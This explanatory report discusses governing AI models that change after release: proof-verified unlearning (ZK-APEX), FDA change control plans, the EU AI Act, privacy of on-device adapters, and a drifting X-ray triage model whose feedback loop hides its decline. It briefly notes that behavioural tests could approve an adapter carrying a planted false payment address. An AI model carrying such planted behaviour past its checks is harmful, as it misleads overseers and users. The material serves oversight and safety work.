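Sometimes neither deleting the adapter nor keeping it is satisfactory. Suppose a company learns that it trained a shared image model on pictures it had no right to use. Phones have since personalised their copies of the model, and each copy should lose what it learned from those pictures but keep what it learned from the phone's owner. *ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the MLSys 2026 conference, presents a way to do this without giving the company access to the personalised model or the phone access to the pictures.

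The company first estimates how much the error on the unwanted pictures would rise if it set a single weight wᵢ of the shared model to zero:

Sᵢ = −gᵢwᵢ + ½cᵢwᵢ²

Here gᵢ is the slope of the error with respect to that weight, and cᵢ is the curvature, or how quickly that slope changes. The company publishes a mask, a list of the weights with the highest scores, and every phone gets the same one. For the image model, the mask covers 4% of the weights in one type of layer.

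The phone sets those weights to zero, which also damages what it learned from its owner. It then adjusts the other weights to compensate. If δ is the vector of all changes and C describes the curvature of the error on the owner's data, the phone minimises

½ δᵀCδ

under the condition that every weight on the mask ends at zero. Take two weights, 0.6 and 0.8, and a matrix C with the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The mask removes the first weight, so δ₁ = −0.6. Leaving the second weight alone gives an estimated loss of 0.36. The best adjustment is δ₂ = +0.3, which raises the second weight to 1.1 and reduces the loss to 0.27.

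Finally, the phone commits to its old weights, its new weights and C, and produces a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the rule. The proof only has to confirm that the masked weights are zero, that the new weights equal the old ones plus δ, and that δ satisfies the equation for the minimum, so it does not repeat the calculation. In the example, that equation is δ₁ + 2δ₂ = 0, which holds because −0.6 + 2 × 0.3 = 0. These checks involve only addition and multiplication, so proving them takes far less computation than proving training.

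The researchers tested the method on an image model personalised with sketches and on OPT-125M, a small language model personalised with Rust code. The table shows accuracy on the data to be forgotten, where lower is better, and on personal data.

| | Image model: forgotten data | Image model: personal data | Language model: forgotten data | Language model: personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 89.5% | 81.0% | 65.3% | 77.4% |
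| Mask only | 50.2% | 74.3% | 61.9% | 71.6% |
| Mask and compensation | 50.2% | 80.9% | 61.8% | 75.6% |
| Full retraining | 50.1% | 81.0% | 61.5% | 77.3% |

Compensation recovered 6.6 of the 6.7 points of personal accuracy that the image model had lost because of the mask, or about 99%. For the language model it recovered 4.0 of 5.8 points, or about 70%. When the researchers personalised the image model with small adapters instead of changing all its weights, compensation recovered about 80%. *Poster* (Maheri, Davidson and Haddadi, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reported 71% for an image model that had to forget birds. The 99% is the highest of these results, but the language model's 70% is more relevant to a writing assistant.

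Generating a proof for the image model took about two hours and 0.7 gigabytes of memory on a machine with 32 virtual processors. The proof was about 400 megabytes and took ten minutes to verify. On an iPhone 14 Pro Max, the researchers timed only single blocks of the model and reported up to a few hours per block. Proofs from a million phones would total 400 terabytes and take one machine 19 years to verify. One proof can cover many deletion requests, so a company could collect requests and send out a mask only occasionally.

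Maheri and colleagues say the proof shows that the procedure was followed, not that the model forgot, which they measure separately by experiment. A phone may also keep a copy of its old model. The company can require that all later predictions come from the weights in the proof, but it can't prove that the copy is gone.

ZK-APEX removes the influence of data that the company holds, so it does not fix a harmful personal adaptation. The company could not calculate a mask from the nurse's messages, because it has never seen them. The compensation step might even preserve the harmful behavior, since its purpose is to keep what the model learned from those messages. The repaired weights also no longer consist of W₀ plus a small adapter, so the phone would need a stored copy of the earlier weights to undo the repair.

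The same division of labour could work for the writing assistant, with the operator publishing one repair for all phones and each phone applying it privately and proving that it had done so. To make the mask, the operator could use its own collection of threatening letters in place of the unwanted pictures. Nobody has tested whether such a mask would stop a model from writing threats if it had learned to do so on the phone. Deleting the adapter does not require the proof that the mask does, because the operator knows W₀ and can compare its hash with a hash of the weights in use, signed by the phone's hardware.

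## What approval covers when a model changes after release

Suppose a company's internal safety board tests the writing assistant's shared model and approves it. Three months later, a million phones each run that model with a different adapter, and the board has tested none of these combinations. Whether those phones still run an approved model depends on what the board approved.

| Object of the approval | Phones still covered after three months | Evidence required |
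|---|---|---|
| A fixed model | Only phones without an adapter | Tests of the exact weights, and a matching hash from each phone |
| A procedure for changing the model | Phones that followed the procedure | Tests of many models that the procedure has produced, and signed evidence from each phone that it followed the procedure |
| A range of permitted behaviour | Phones whose current model stays within the range | A behavioural test of every new adapter |

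China's medical device regulator does not allow devices to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. A manufacturer that retrains a model on new data must apply for approval again if the difference in performance from the registered version is statistically significant. Whether it is depends heavily on how many patients are tested. If a model that detected 90% of sick patients detects 85% after retraining, tests on 100 sick patients before and after will usually show no significant difference, but tests on 1,000 will usually show one.

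To approve a procedure, the board needs to know what kinds of models it produces. The board could train adapters on the messages of 300 volunteers and find that all of them are safe. By the rule of three, up to 1% of adapters from similar owners could still be unsafe, which is 10,000 phones in the fleet. Reducing that limit to 100 phones would take 30,000 volunteers. People who agree to share their messages may also write differently from other owners.

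If the board approves a range of behaviour, approval doesn't depend on how a phone arrived at its model. For example, the board might allow any adapter that fails fewer than 15 of 300 safety prompts. But the range covers only behaviour that somebody thought to test, so an adapter with a planted false payment address could still be approved.

For the writing assistant, the board should approve a procedure that ends with a behavioural test on each phone, since neither the procedure nor the test is enough alone.

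### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices get approval for future changes along with the device itself. It explained how in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and issued the current version of this guidance (2025) the following August. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make;
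- a protocol for developing, testing and installing them, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, separately and together.

The guidance is not binding, but an approved plan has legal force. A manufacturer that departs from the plan will probably need a new application before making the change, and the FDA can seize devices or go to court.

The 2024 version asks manufacturers to state whether software will install each change automatically or a person will be involved, and whether every device will get the same change. If changes will differ between hospitals or patients, the plan should explain which local conditions justify this and how often updates will occur, which can range from once a year to continuously. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) lists the same points in its summary of the August version. The FDA is willing to consider automatic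 changes, but suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for them and discuss them with the agency first.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains it for patients with a particular condition, checks the new version against patient outcomes and installs it only at the hospitals concerned. It doesn't need to submit a new application. But if the manufacturer has to judge the software's answers by a different standard from the one in its plan, it must apply again, even though the plan included the change itself.

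In another example, a manufacturer may retrain a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms, as long as it detects nearly as many emergencies as the original. If retraining also enables the monitor to predict emergencies, the manufacturer can't advertise this ability without a new application. The plan therefore covers only the improvements it names, within limits.

Manufacturers should compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. The comparison with the original would expose the gradual decline described earlier. If a change fails its acceptance criteria and the failure can't be resolved, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out.

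The FDA is less definite about what happens after installation. It expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance, and accepts that monitoring may differ for local and automatic updates. An appendix lists nine questions about monitoring, such as how the manufacturer will track harm from different updates and notice worse performance in groups of patients. The last is whether there will be criteria or a plan for returning devices to a previous version, "if applicable". A manufacturer could therefore have a detailed plan for updating a model but only a brief plan for rolling it back.

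*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA wants to finalise during the 2027 fiscal year its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, and to draft advice on generative AI. The FDA (2026) had already asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor medical devices that use generative AI. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, calls the proposal "competency-based", which suggests a move towards approving a range of behaviour.

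### Approved devices are mostly locked

By June 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use machine learning. *AEGIS*, which proposes a system for governing such devices after release, reports that manufacturers generally lock the models after approval.

Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, shows how manufacturers now use change control plans. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the device's updated model had to meet the same targets for overall accuracy as the original and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. The updated model is also locked, so the device does not adapt itself at each hospital. There is no well-known example of an authorised device that adapts itself in this way, although one may exist.

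A plan also requires the manufacturer to know how its model changes. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* points out that companies offering closed models over the internet often don't disclose how they train and update them. A hospital supplier that builds on such a model can describe its own adapter in a plan, but not the next version of the underlying model.

### The EU AI Act

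The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Before releasing such a system, a company must assess whether it complies with the Act. The company must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or any change in the system's purpose.

Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider set them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment. To qualify, the provider must document the permitted results as well as the training procedure.

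Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Providers must also address any loops that remain. If the rule applied to the writing assistant, it would clearly cover the hostile messages that re-entered its training data.

Under Article 72, providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, so they can check that it still complies. The data may come from the organisations that use the system, which the Act calls deployers, or from other sources. Providers must describe this monitoring in a plan.

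In December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already regulated under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

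Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it covers quality management. Providers therefore have little detailed guidance on what evidence will be enough for a model that differs at every site.

Until then, medical devices remain subject to the EU's existing device law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that an update can trigger a new assessment under that law, and that the cost often leads manufacturers to sell static models. The proposed reform would introduce change control plans, but only for changes that a manufacturer can foresee when applying.

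The writing assistant would probably not count as high-risk in ordinary use. No regulator would have to approve it, so the company's own board would decide whether to do so.

### Are updates and adapters personal data?

EU data protection law applies to any information about an identifiable person. The test in *Federated Learning* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) briefing mentioned earlier, is whether someone can extract information about a person from the weights or updates that the participants exchange. The organisation responsible for the processing has to apply this test case by case, when it designs the system. The EDPS oversees the EU's own institutions. Its briefing describes the technology and is not a formal policy position.

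A single readable update from a known phone is the most likely to count as personal data. Reconstructing text from it is difficult and usually recovers only part of the text, but that part may include a name and an illness. A sum of updates from 5,000 phones with strong differential privacy is much less likely to count as personal data. The merged model needs to be assessed separately, because models can memorise parts of their training data.

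The briefing does not discuss adapters separately, but its reasoning suggests that the operator should treat a personal adapter as personal data, because it learns from one person's messages. The adapter may also hold information about other people, such as the neighbour in the threatening letter.

The law still applies to an adapter that stays on the phone. The EDPS explains that local training needs a legal basis, transparency towards the people concerned and adequate security. An operator that designs the training program can't avoid responsibility just because the program runs on the user's phone.

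Saving old versions of a model adds to the privacy risk. The UK government guide *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, 2024) advises organisations to consider attackers who observe how a model changes over time. A phone that keeps 60 nightly adapters for rollback also keeps a record of 59 changes, each of which might reveal something about that day's messages. The phone should encrypt these copies and delete them once they are no longer useful for rollback.

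### Monitoring without collecting more than necessary

The duty to minimise data is compatible with the duty to monitor, even though monitoring seems to require more data. Minimisation means using no more personal data than a stated purpose requires, so it doesn't prohibit monitoring. The EDPS itself notes that systems which learn in use need continuous testing. But the operator has to show that a less intrusive method would not be enough.

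For known faults, such as a model no longer refusing requests it used to refuse, on-device tests largely resolve the conflict between auditing the model and keeping users' data on their devices. The server receives only a total of the test results across devices, with noise added. Collecting users' messages to measure the same thing would be hard to justify.

These tests don't help with a fault nobody has anticipated. The operator could use secure hardware to search uploaded messages for unfamiliar problems, but encryption doesn't make the messages anonymous, so the operator would still need a legal basis and a good reason for the upload. The EDPS lists secure hardware among several safeguards and warns that no privacy technology is sufficient alone.

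It would be reasonable to test on the device first and use secure hardware only for questions that those tests can't answer. Neither is needed for a single complaint, because the operator can ask the owner to send the offending suggestion, though the owner can refuse.

### A diagnostic model that drifts

Suppose a hospital uses a model that moves chest X-rays with a likely collapsed lung to the front of the queue. The model adapts every month to the hospital's images and its radiologists' reports. At release, it detected 92% of collapsed lungs. The approved plan requires every new version to stay within three percentage points of that rate. Then the hospital installs a new X-ray machine, and the detection rate falls to 84%.

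The monthly test may miss this. The model flags 84 of 100 patients with a collapsed lung. The radiologists confirm these and find ten of the other 16, but they miss six because they read unflagged images less carefully. The reports therefore contain 94 cases, of which the model flagged 84, or 89%, so the new version passes. The six missed cases enter the next round of training as normal lungs, which is the kind of feedback loop that Article 15 addresses.

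The hospital can measure the true rate only with diagnoses that don't depend on the model, such as those from later scans or from radiologists who can't see which images the model flagged. Even then, it needs about 100 confirmed cases before a fall from 92% to 84% reaches three standard errors, which takes ten months at ten cases a month. Ten such hospitals using the same fixed model could pool their cases and find the fault in one month, but results from other hospitals are weak evidence about a model that has adapted to this one. Local adaptation therefore makes faults slower to detect as well as more varied.

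The hospital has to run the test that would reveal a decline, because it has the images and diagnoses. Under the AI Act, it will have to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and report risks, while the provider analyses performance. For this analysis, the provider needs only counts for each model version and machine, not the X-rays. In the United States, the FDA expects the manufacturer to monitor the device. *AEGIS* notes that gradual deterioration is not a reportable event, so the manufacturer can't rely on the agency's database of harmful events to reveal it.

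The hospital can stop using the model at once, and Article 26 of the AI Act will require it to do so if it has reason to believe the system poses a risk to health or safety. The manufacturer normally decides whether to install another version. A hospital that substantially modifies the model itself would take on the provider's legal duties. The plan should therefore name a fallback version and authorise the hospital to switch to it without waiting for the manufacturer.

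In this case, the original model may be no better, because nobody has tested it on the new machine. Rolling back the model undoes its adaptation, but the hospital still has the new machine. Until one version passes an independent test on the new images, the safe option is for radiologists to read the X-rays without the model's ranking.

The responsibilities are less clear if the hospital built the model itself. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, for a separate US framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. Gottlieb argues that these centres should be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices.

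**What records are needed.** The hospital and the manufacturer should be able to reconstruct what happened from records of:

- the hash of each model version, its parent version and the dates of its use;
- the training program, its settings and the period that the training data came from;
- every test result, including failures, and the source of the correct diagnoses;
- the version that ranked each patient's X-ray, which only the hospital needs to keep;
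- the alarm, the decision to stop or revert, and who made it.

The FDA also asks whether manufacturers will rerun earlier patients' data on an updated model and tell patients about important differences. In this example, rerunning the X-rays could find some of the six people whose collapsed lungs everyone missed, but only if the hospital knows which X-rays to check. The AI Act will require deployers to keep automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. If the hospital discovers the fault after ten months and has kept only the last six months of logs, it can't identify the patients affected in the first four months.
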